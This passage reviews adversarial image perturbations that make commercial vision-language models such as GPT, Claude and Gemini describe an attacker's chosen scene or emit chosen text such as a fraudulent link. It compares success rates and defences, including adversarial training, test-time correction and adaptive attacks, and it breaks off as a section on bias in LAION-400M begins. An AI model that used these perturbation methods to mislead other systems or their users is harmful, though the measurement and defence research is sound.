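Separately trained encoders learn to represent images in similar ways. If two encoders both place photos of boats close together and far from photos of sheep, a change that moves a boat photo towards the sheep photos in one encoder will often do so in the other.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this resemblance. They ran 1,000 captioned photos through two CLIP encoders and two open generative models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, and compared the results with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

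$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

*X* and *Y* each hold one encoder's vectors, one per photo, after subtracting that encoder's average vector, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The CKA score is 1 when both encoders arrange the photos in the same way relative to one another, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. The later layers of the CLIP encoders resembled those of the encoders inside the generative models. Nie and colleagues point out that a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on a closed commercial model.

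The pattern of successes gives this some indirect support. Nie and colleagues used CLIP encoders to attack 24 models, and the most vulnerable, with a 95.5% success rate, was LLaVA, which contains one of OpenAI's own CLIP encoders. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), computing the perturbation on one CLIP encoder instead of three cut the success rate from 76.8% to 23.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 44.5% to 6.0% on GPT-5.4. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a generative vision-language model.) A change that works on several encoders is more likely to depend on something they share than on a quirk of one of them.

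Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded only 28.0% of the time on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, although it did well on other models whose encoders come from the same SigLIP family.

### Results on recent commercial models

The usual test pairs 1,000 photos with 1,000 randomly chosen target photos. The attacker makes small changes to each photo so that a model will describe the target instead. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original photo showed a butterfly and the target showed a person in bed with cats. Given the altered butterfly photo, GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and most of the other models shown described someone sleeping among cats.

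Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten models that they call frontier models. M-Attack, an attack from 2025, managed 36.2%:

| Model | M-Attack | Nie and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
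| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 70.6% |

Some of these models are not quite "frontier" models, since the Gemini and Step models are small, fast versions, and all the major developers have since released stronger ones.

The limit was 16/255, sixteen times the limit that was enough to fool CLIP when the attacker had full access to it. The attack needed a larger limit partly because the attacker did not know the target model and partly because steering a description towards a chosen scene is harder than causing any error. Changes this large may not be imperceptible in every image. They moved colour values by about 9 steps on average, which could be hard to see in foliage but might show against a clear sky. Some models' descriptions mentioned the distortion. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called one picture a "distorted,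 glitched image" while describing the boats from the target. With smaller limits, the average success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a different attack on five newer models in August 2026 and reported an average of 66.7%. They had run the same attack, with the same image pairs, on six earlier models:

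| Developer | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The 8-point drop overstates the progress, because OpenAI's models were the hardest to attack in both groups and make up three of the five newer ones. If each developer counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%. OpenAI's newer models seem somewhat more resistant to this attack, while Google's newer model does not.

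In November, Shahgir and colleagues raised the success rate of an existing attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by 4.4 points. They also found a way to produce perturbations that succeeded on 54.9% of ImageNet pairs and used about a hundredth of the computation of a leading attack. They mention protective uses for attacks that need so little computation, including making CAPTCHAs harder for bots, hiding faces from recognition systems and discouraging companies from training on images without permission.

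### What counts as a success

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a description can be partly right. Most of these studies therefore use a language model as a judge:

1. The model under attack describes the perturbed image and, separately, the target image.
2. The judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.
3. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

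For *N* images with scores $s_i$ and a threshold τ (unrelated to CLIP's temperature), the success rate is

$$\text{success rate}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > \tau\}$$

which is just the percentage of scores above τ. The judge's instructions put descriptions with the same subject but missing details at 0.5 to 0.7, and descriptions that share only a general theme at 0.3 to 0.5. They also tell the judge to ignore fine details. A success can therefore retain much of the original picture. When Nie and colleagues attacked a photo of a motorboat, with sheep in a field as the target, several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some of them mentioned the Yamaha brand.

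Suppose that ten descriptions score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45, 0.6, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.9. Their average is 0.44, but the success rate is 70% with a threshold of 0.3, 40% with 0.5 and 10% with 0.8. Success rates in real tests also depend heavily on the threshold. When Yuan and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, their success rate rose from 44.5% to 75.4% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 94.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the best attack in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) averaged only 20% on four commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes raising the threshold as a shift from basic relevance to near-identical meaning.

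Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use 0.3 as their standard threshold, so their rates of 97.0% on GPT-5, 85.0% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't be compared with rates scored at 0.5. The rates from human raters were slightly lower, at 92.0%, 79.0% and 62.0%.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues gave the same descriptions to two judge models, and the more lenient one counted most pairs as successes at a threshold of 0.5. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack, used both a judge and a test of how many keywords from the target appeared in the description. For one version of the attack on GPT-4o, the success rate was 85% with the judge and 70%, 43% or 14% with the keyword test, depending on how many keywords had to match.

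At 0.5, the judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success. Two older attacks averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% across Nie and colleagues' ten models. Gemma 3 27B is again an exception, since four attacks that almost never worked on other models scored 9% to 16% on it.

Even with the same nominal threshold, limit and sources of images, teams get different rates for the same attack:

| Attack and target model | Nie and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
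|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

The teams set up the older attacks differently. Jia and colleagues computed M-Attack on five encoders and Nie and colleagues on three, while Yuan and colleagues switched off one component of M-Attack-V2. Jia and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, but that would raise their success rates, so it doesn't explain why their rates are mostly among the lowest.

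The choice of images can shift a result by a similar amount. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0% on six commercial models with all 1,000 image pairs, but 85.5% with the 100 pairs they used to choose its settings. Two older attacks also scored about 10 points higher on those 100 pairs, which were probably just easier. Nie and colleagues' results for the smaller limits are all whole percentages, which suggests they also come from about 100 images per model.

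So the gap between 77.1% and 66.7% is almost no help in judging whether the newer models are more robust. The same applies to the "over 90%" in the M-Attack paper's title, which refers to GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the images, the judge and the threshold stay the same.

In one test, Nie and colleagues measured the attack's effect without using a judge. They asked six commercial models questions about the original photos and compared the answers with reference answers. After the attack, exact matches fell from 50.3% to 12.1%, and a looser accuracy score fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The models had lost most of the information needed to answer, whatever the right threshold for descriptions may be.

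### Does more reasoning help?

Extra reasoning before answering has made little difference so far. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without it, on 1,000 image pairs each:

| Model | Without extra reasoning | With extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently help the models resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. They warn that reasoning can amplify the error, but if this test also used about 100 images, a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

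Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins, so the language model reasons from the wrong evidence. This fits the results, although the remarks about glitched images show that the corruption isn't always complete. A model could in principle use such glitches to recognise an attack. The prompts in these tests asked what the image showed, so it remains open whether more reasoning would help if they asked about tampering.

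## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Once a perturbation has corrupted an encoder's output, extra reasoning does little to repair it, so most defences act earlier. Developers can train the encoder on perturbed images, which gives partial protection but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They can instead leave the encoder's training unchanged and try to undo any perturbation in each submitted image. This lowers accuracy only slightly, but in the clearest tests so far, most of the protection disappeared when the attacker knew about the defence.

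### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\text{loss}(\theta;\, x,\, y)\,\big]$$

The attacker moves afterwards, with the weights already fixed, and looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. A defender who expects this should judge the weights by the loss after the attacker's best move. Putting the attacker's maximum in place of the ordinary loss gives adversarial training:

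$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, the program

1. calculates how each colour value affects the loss and moves every value one small step in the direction that raises it;
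2. pulls back any value that has gone past the limit ε;
3. repeats both steps a few times;
4. updates the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images.

Adversarial training needs another pass through the network each time it repeats the attack step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that it often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training.

An invented example shows why making a classifier more robust tends to lower its accuracy. The classifier adds up feature values and is right whenever the total is positive. One strong feature contributes +1 in 90% of images and −1 in the rest, while a hundred weak features each contribute +0.02 in every image. An attacker can lower each feature's value by 0.04.

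| Features used | Total without attack | Accuracy | Total under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 3 or 1 | 100% | −1.04 or −3.04 | 0% |
| The strong one only | 1 or −1 | 90% | 0.96 or −1.04 | 90% |

Ordinary training selects the model in the top row. Adversarial training selects the one below it, whose accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) is 10 points lower. The faint features were good evidence, but an attacker could reverse them all at once.

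### Three choices of loss

The best-known methods for CLIP differ mainly in the loss that goes inside the maximum. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a pretrained image encoder on ImageNet and its labels:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class among the descriptions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The loss is low as long as the perturbed image stays closest to the right description, so it doesn't penalize the encoder for forgetting other things it had learned, such as how to tell apart flowers that ImageNet doesn't list.

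Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. Write $f_\theta$ for the encoder during fine-tuning and $f_0$ for a frozen copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \big\|_2^2$$

FARE trains a new encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding as CLIP's original encoder gave the unperturbed image. This training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

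Delta-CLIP, from *Double Visual Defense*, has perturbed images from the start of the image encoder's training. It puts CLIP's own contrastive loss inside the maximum:

$$L_{\text{Delta-CLIP}} = \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{contrastive}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\; \text{caption}_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

The attacker now tries to make images match the wrong captions in the batch, so the training covers everything that web captions describe. The text encoder was pretrained on clean data and stayed frozen. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs and used 5.8 billion image samples, more than two thousand times as many as FARE used.

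### Why FARE's encoder fits an existing model

The maximum in FARE's loss includes the case δ = 0, where the image is unaltered. If the loss is close to zero, the new encoder must therefore give clean images almost the same embeddings as the old one. A connecting layer trained on the old embeddings can then use the new ones without retraining.

TeCoA offers no such guarantee, partly because its loss depends only on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction and have the same similarity with every text, so TeCoA training can replace one with the other without changing the loss. But LLaVA uses vectors at their original lengths, so these two are very different inputs to its connecting layer.

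Zero-shot classification also survives the change. A bound that Schlarmann and colleagues prove implies that, for any text *t* with embedding *g*(*t*),

$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x), g(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}\, \big\|f_\theta(x) - f_0(x)\big\|_2$$

If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.05, none of its similarities can change by more than 0.01. The dog photo from the first section, which matched "dog" better than "cat" by 0.03, would keep its label because that gap could shrink by at most 0.02.

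The argument strictly covers only the single embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA uses the vectors for individual patches, so the swap has to be tested by experiment. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, LLaVA scored 74.5% with its original encoder, 71.7% with FARE's and 66.9% with TeCoA's, all without retraining. Both replacements had been trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255. When an attacker with full access perturbed the photos within that limit, the scores were 2.9%, 34.9% and 33.8% respectively. FARE's advantage over TeCoA here was mainly in accuracy on unperturbed photos.

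### How much accuracy survives an attack?

The table compares the three methods under one attack with a limit of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured both for Delta-CLIP and competing methods. The zeros in the top row come from a higher-resolution version of the same encoder.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
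| OpenAI's CLIP, no defence | 75.5% / 0% | 70.8% / 0% | 68.9% / 0% | 77.9% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 37.8% / 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.8% / 12.7% |
| Delta-CLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 46.1% / 21.6% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.7% / 88.0% |

TeCoA performs well on ImageNet, which it was trained on, but poorly on almost every other dataset. FARE keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA on cars, but is slightly less robust on all three other datasets. Delta-CLIP is far ahead of both except on satellite images, where its accuracy was 37.8% on clean images but only 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% under attack for FARE.

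Delta-CLIP's lead isn't a fair measure of its loss function, because the model also has a larger encoder, sees images at higher resolution, and trained on DataComp's filtered pairs with extra machine-written captions. Its developers say it became robust with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they compare Delta-CLIP with OpenAI's older model. The undefended model that Gadre and colleagues trained on DataComp's filtered pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet with a smaller encoder, over 4 points more than Delta-CLIP. That model also trained for longer, so the amount of accuracy lost to the defence is uncertain, but it's probably not zero.

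Few developers can afford to train from scratch, and research in 2026 has continued to look for better ways to fine-tune. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, propose AdvFLYP, which borrows CLIP's contrastive loss and a million pairs from LAION-400M but starts from a pretrained encoder. A fuller version adds penalties for moving too far from the original encoder's outputs. They compared it with older methods, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet. PMG-AFT ties the new model's predictions to the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR does the same for the image areas that the model attends to. All the models used the medium CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, and the attacks had a limit of 1/255. The results are averages over 14 datasets:

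| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and is the harder test. In that test, AdvFLYP with penalties beats TeCoA by 4.5 points on clean images and 5.5 under attack. AdvFLYP still loses 6 points of clean accuracy and fails on more than 60% of attacked images at the smallest perturbation limit anyone uses. At 4/255, the same encoder was only 4.0% accurate under attack.

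If TGA-ZSR's 0.07% is right, the method made it harder for PGD to find harmful perturbations without making them any rarer. But Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, measured 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. They fine-tuned it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set with fewer classes, and averaged over a slightly different list of datasets. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a fall to nearly zero, so one of the two implementations may be faulty.

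Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, replaces the single description "A photo of a dog" with five richer ones from a language model, so the attacker must push the image away from all of them. SAFT scored 55.3% on clean images and 35.4% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 54.6% and 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Its lead over TGA-ZSR was 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack.

### Robust encoders inside generative models

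Generative models benefit too. The next table compares versions of LLaVA when the attacker has full access to the model. The TextVQA questions are about writing in photos. For the last three rows, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with Delta-CLIP as its image encoder. For the last two, they also perturbed the images during training so that the language model would learn to answer despite the attack.

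| LLaVA version | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 19.5% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 26.2% |
| Delta-CLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 42.7% |
| Delta-CLIP, perturbed at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| Delta-CLIP, perturbed at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 38.2% |

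The second round of adversarial training helps most against larger perturbations, but training at 8/255 lowers the score on clean questions by 5 points. It also requires a robust encoder to start with, as training collapsed with ordinary CLIP. The fine-tuned encoders are much worse at reading text in images, and TeCoA's score on TextVQA is little more than half that of the original encoder.

Some attackers want an exact output, such as a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. LLaVA with its original encoder produced the attacker's text every time at 2/255. With the TeCoA or FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never did at 2/255 or 4/255. That protection doesn't extend to the larger perturbations that researchers use against commercial chatbots. At 16/255, similar attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time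 with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the most robust Delta-CLIP version. A model that describes the wrong scene also counts as having resisted, so TeCoA's better result than FARE's is less impressive than it seems.

FARE also blocked transfer attacks. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo, which uses the same OpenAI encoder as LLaVA, cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. But the test only used perturbations computed on models with OpenAI's original encoder. FARE's weights are public, so a real attacker could compute perturbations against the FARE encoder directly.

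Some of the remaining weakness may come from FARE's narrow objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* that keeping image embeddings stable doesn't directly protect the match between image and text, which attacks on generative models exploit. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a second loss that pulls each perturbed image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classification, captioning and visual question answering, again by replacing only LLaVA's encoder.

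### Correcting images at test time

Test-time defences avoid the cost of adversarial training. Some adjust the text prompt for each image, while others change the image or its embedding. TTC, short for test-time counterattack, uses the attacker's own method. It looks for a second small perturbation that moves the image's embedding *f*(*x*) as far as possible from where it is now:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon'} \big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big\|_2$$

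TTC moves an image's embedding away from its current position, which may help if an attacker has put it there. It first adds a little random noise to decide whether to act, because attacked images can be unusually stable under weak noise. Its weakness is that the formula doesn't specify where the embedding should go instead. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found that TTC's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, fell from 78.8% under a weak one-step attack at 1/255 to 26.3% under a 100-step attack at 4/255. Their method, MAC, counterattacks several altered copies of the image, with more force on copies that seem more corrupted, and kept 80.6%.

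ATAC, from Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, estimates a direction for the correction. It makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes the difference $d_i$ between the original's embedding and each copy's. It then measures how well the differences agree with their average $\bar d$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(d_i,\, \bar d)$$

Flips and rotations tend to disrupt a perturbation, so the embeddings of an attacked image's five copies should all shift in a similar direction. For a clean image, the shifts are more scattered. If the agreement between the shifts is above 0.85, ATAC moves the image's embedding by seven times the average shift. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged.

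ATAC and TTC each take about five times as long as undefended CLIP to process an image, while R-TPT, which tunes the prompt for every image, takes about 250 times as long. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, with ATAC averaging 60.2% across 13 datasets, compared with 62.6% for undefended CLIP.

A more unusual defence plants a backdoor in the defender's own model. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues edit one layer of CLIP so that it responds strongly to the internal changes that perturbations typically cause, and weakly to clean images. When the response passes a threshold, the defence adds a small perturbation that moves the image's representation first away from its current position and then towards those of clean images. Over 16 datasets, average accuracy under attack with perturbations of size 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed largely intact.

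### Label leakage

ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 20 points above its own clean accuracy, even though an attack should not make a model more accurate. On Country211, a test of naming the country where a photo was taken, it scored 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones, about four times as high.

The explanation is that the attack had used the right answer. To make a model err, the standard attack pushes each image away from its correct class, and the direction of that push reveals what the class was. A defence that reverses the push can recover the answer even for images that the undefended model had already got wrong. This is label leakage. Suppose that undefended CLIP gets 60 of 100 photos right:

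| Test | Right, of the 60 | Right, of the other 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack on all 100, no defence | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Attack on all 100, with the defence | 50 | 30 | 80% |
| Attack on the 60 only, with the defence | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The defence restores 50 of the 60 answers that the attack had made wrong. The other 30 correct answers arise because the evaluator knew the labels and encoded them in the perturbations. A real attacker has no reason to perturb a photo that the model already gets wrong.

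Su and Balogh tested this explanation themselves, to their credit. They ran attacks that gave away less about the label, on six datasets where ATAC had averaged 81.4%:

| Attack on ATAC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Standard, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| Stops as soon as CLIP errs | 54.1% |
| Pushes towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |
| Moves the embedding without using labels | 37.5% |

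A perturbation large enough to ruin the image for a human viewer made the defence more accurate, because it carried more information about the label. With less of this information, accuracy fell by about a third when the attack stopped early and by more than half in the other two cases. Average accuracy then no longer exceeded clean accuracy.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, limit the problem by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP gets right and leaving the others unaltered. This removes the 30 extra answers in the example. A defence can still infer the label from the perturbation on the attacked images, and their results contain signs of this. One older defence, AOM, scored higher under a 100-step attack at 4/255 (61.1%) than on clean images (51.9%).

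Their own defence chooses how strongly to correct each image by comparing the effects of weak and stronger noise. Averaged over 12 datasets, it scored 65.4% on clean images and between 58% and 61% under attack at every perturbation limit from 1/255 to 16/255, while the best rival fell to 13.3% at 16/255. But its accuracy rose from 58.5% at 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255, and true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the limit, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still use smaller ones. The results show that the defence recognises and reverses large perturbations from a standard attack, but other perturbations within 16/255 may still defeat it.

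### When the attacker knows the defence

Malik and colleagues assume an attacker who has CLIP's public weights but doesn't know that a defence is in place. That's plausible for a private system whose owner doesn't disclose the defence, but it's a poor assumption for a published defence that many people use. It also makes comparisons with adversarial training misleading, because an attack on a fine-tuned encoder uses the changed weights and so automatically accounts for the defence, while an attack on plain CLIP doesn't account for a later correction.

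An adaptive attack targets the model and defence together. Su and Balogh designed two against ATAC. The "lure" attack deliberately triggers the correction and looks for perturbations that still cause an error afterwards, while the "avoid" attack tries to keep the correction from triggering. They ran comparable attacks on TTC. These are the averages over six datasets at 4/255:

| Defence | Standard attack | Avoid | Lure |
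|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

Both defences lost more than 90% of their robustness under the lure attack. Attacking ATAC takes an extra 0.65 seconds per image, which Su and Balogh count as a benefit, but such a short delay is unlikely to deter an attacker.

ATAC's remaining 7.2% still compares fairly well with some adversarial training. On the same six datasets, the study's TeCoA and PMG-AFT encoders averaged 6.8% and 7.6%, but their training had reduced clean accuracy to 33% and 34%, while ATAC kept 57%. Those encoders were trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, however. The larger TeCoA and FARE encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet kept about 32% at the same limit, averaged over 13 mostly different datasets. The 7.2% is also an upper bound on ATAC's worst-case accuracy, since it comes from the first attacks designed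 for it and a better attack could only lower it.

Robustness from adversarial training deserves more trust than robustness from test-time defences, even where the robustness scores are lower. A test-time defence may still be worth adding to a private system, because it will stop attackers who don't expect it.

### Robust encoders on difficult natural images

Accuracy on standard test sets understates what adversarial training costs. In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models, including six TeCoA and FARE encoders, on images that are difficult without any pixel-level perturbation. They used three main types of case:

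| Type of case | Test images | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally difficult photos | ImageNet-A | Robust CLIP: 34.2% |
| Misleading words on objects | RTA-100 | Robust CLIP: 31.6% |
| Strange scenes from text prompts | Generated pictures of ten animals | Standard CLIP: 38.3% |

On the first two types, the robust encoders did worse than standard CLIP, although their accuracy on ImageNet itself was comparable. SigLIP 2 was the best model overall. For the third type, the team used a search program to find prompts that generated pictures that fooled a classifier. One such prompt described green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. Standard CLIP's low score therefore partly reflects how the team chose the pictures, and an image generator may not always produce a recognisable animal from such a prompt.

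The loss on naturally difficult photos is the best established of these results, because two other teams found it independently. In the earlier comparison at 4/255, TeCoA's clean accuracy fell by less than a point on ImageNet but from 70.8% to 19.8% on ImageNet-A. The small drop on ImageNet doesn't rule out a general loss of accuracy, because TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels, which keeps its score there high. The encoders had become weaker in general. Across 13 other datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues found that average clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.2% with TeCoA and to 61.1% with FARE.

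Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could lower accuracy even without perturbations. Su and Balogh's results include a control, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ordinary Tiny-ImageNet images. Its average accuracy fell from 62.6% to 56.6%, while TeCoA's fell to 35.6% after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The perturbations therefore seem to account for most of the loss of accuracy, at least on ordinary test images.

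Xing and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether different data or a different objective would help. They compared PMG-AFT, which had learned to classify ImageNet photos, with AdvFLYP, which had learned to match web images to captions. All these scores are for clean images:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 65.1% | 29.7% | 33.3% |
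| PMG-AFT, ImageNet photos | 61.7% | 59.9% | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties, web pairs | 52.4% | 60.4% | 13.3% | 22.4% |

Changing both the data and the objective, as AdvFLYP does, raised accuracy on the difficult photos in ImageNet-A by only about one point. AdvFLYP was much less accurate than PMG-AFT on ImageNet, so its effective robustness is better, but it still lost more than half of CLIP's original accuracy on ImageNet-A. Both changes seem to matter for robustness to attack. When the team wrote captions for ImageNet's photos and trained on them with the contrastive loss, the encoder resisted attacks better than encoders trained with the older methods, but not as well as AdvFLYP.

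Both encoders in the table were briefly trained on perturbed images. This may have taught them to ignore fine detail, which would fit the invented example of strong and faint features. Renditions such as paintings and cartoons have little fine detail to lose, and accuracy on ImageNet-R, which consists of such images, fell by only about 5 points. Difficult photos may depend on fine detail much more. An encoder that ignores it would still detect large, high-contrast letters but lose the texture of the object beside them, which could explain the poor results on misleading words. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust versions of LLaVA at 16/255, the perturbations began to contain partly legible pieces of the text that the attacker wanted the model to write.

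Delta-CLIP's results suggest that much longer adversarial training harms accuracy less. The model scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A, close to the 46.5% of an undefended large CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and it beat that model on ObjectNet. But its larger encoder and higher resolution probably helped. For OpenAI's CLIP, higher resolution alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 70.8% to 77.5%. Separating these effects would require training the same encoder twice on the same web pairs, with and without perturbations.

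## Does bias in the web data appear in the pretrained model?

Published encoders differ in size, training data and much else, so the drawbacks of adversarial training are hard to isolate. The causes of social bias are also hard to isolate. An encoder that links men with crime could have learned the link from web captions, but web datasets don't record who appears in the images, so researchers mostly had to assume that the data were responsible. Girrbach and colleagues have since labelled the people in most of LAION-400M and compared the labels with the biases of CLIP models trained on it. The models' associations between gender and social roles closely follow those in the data, but the comparison for race was inconclusive. Studies also disagree about whether larger datasets make stereotypes worse.

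### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

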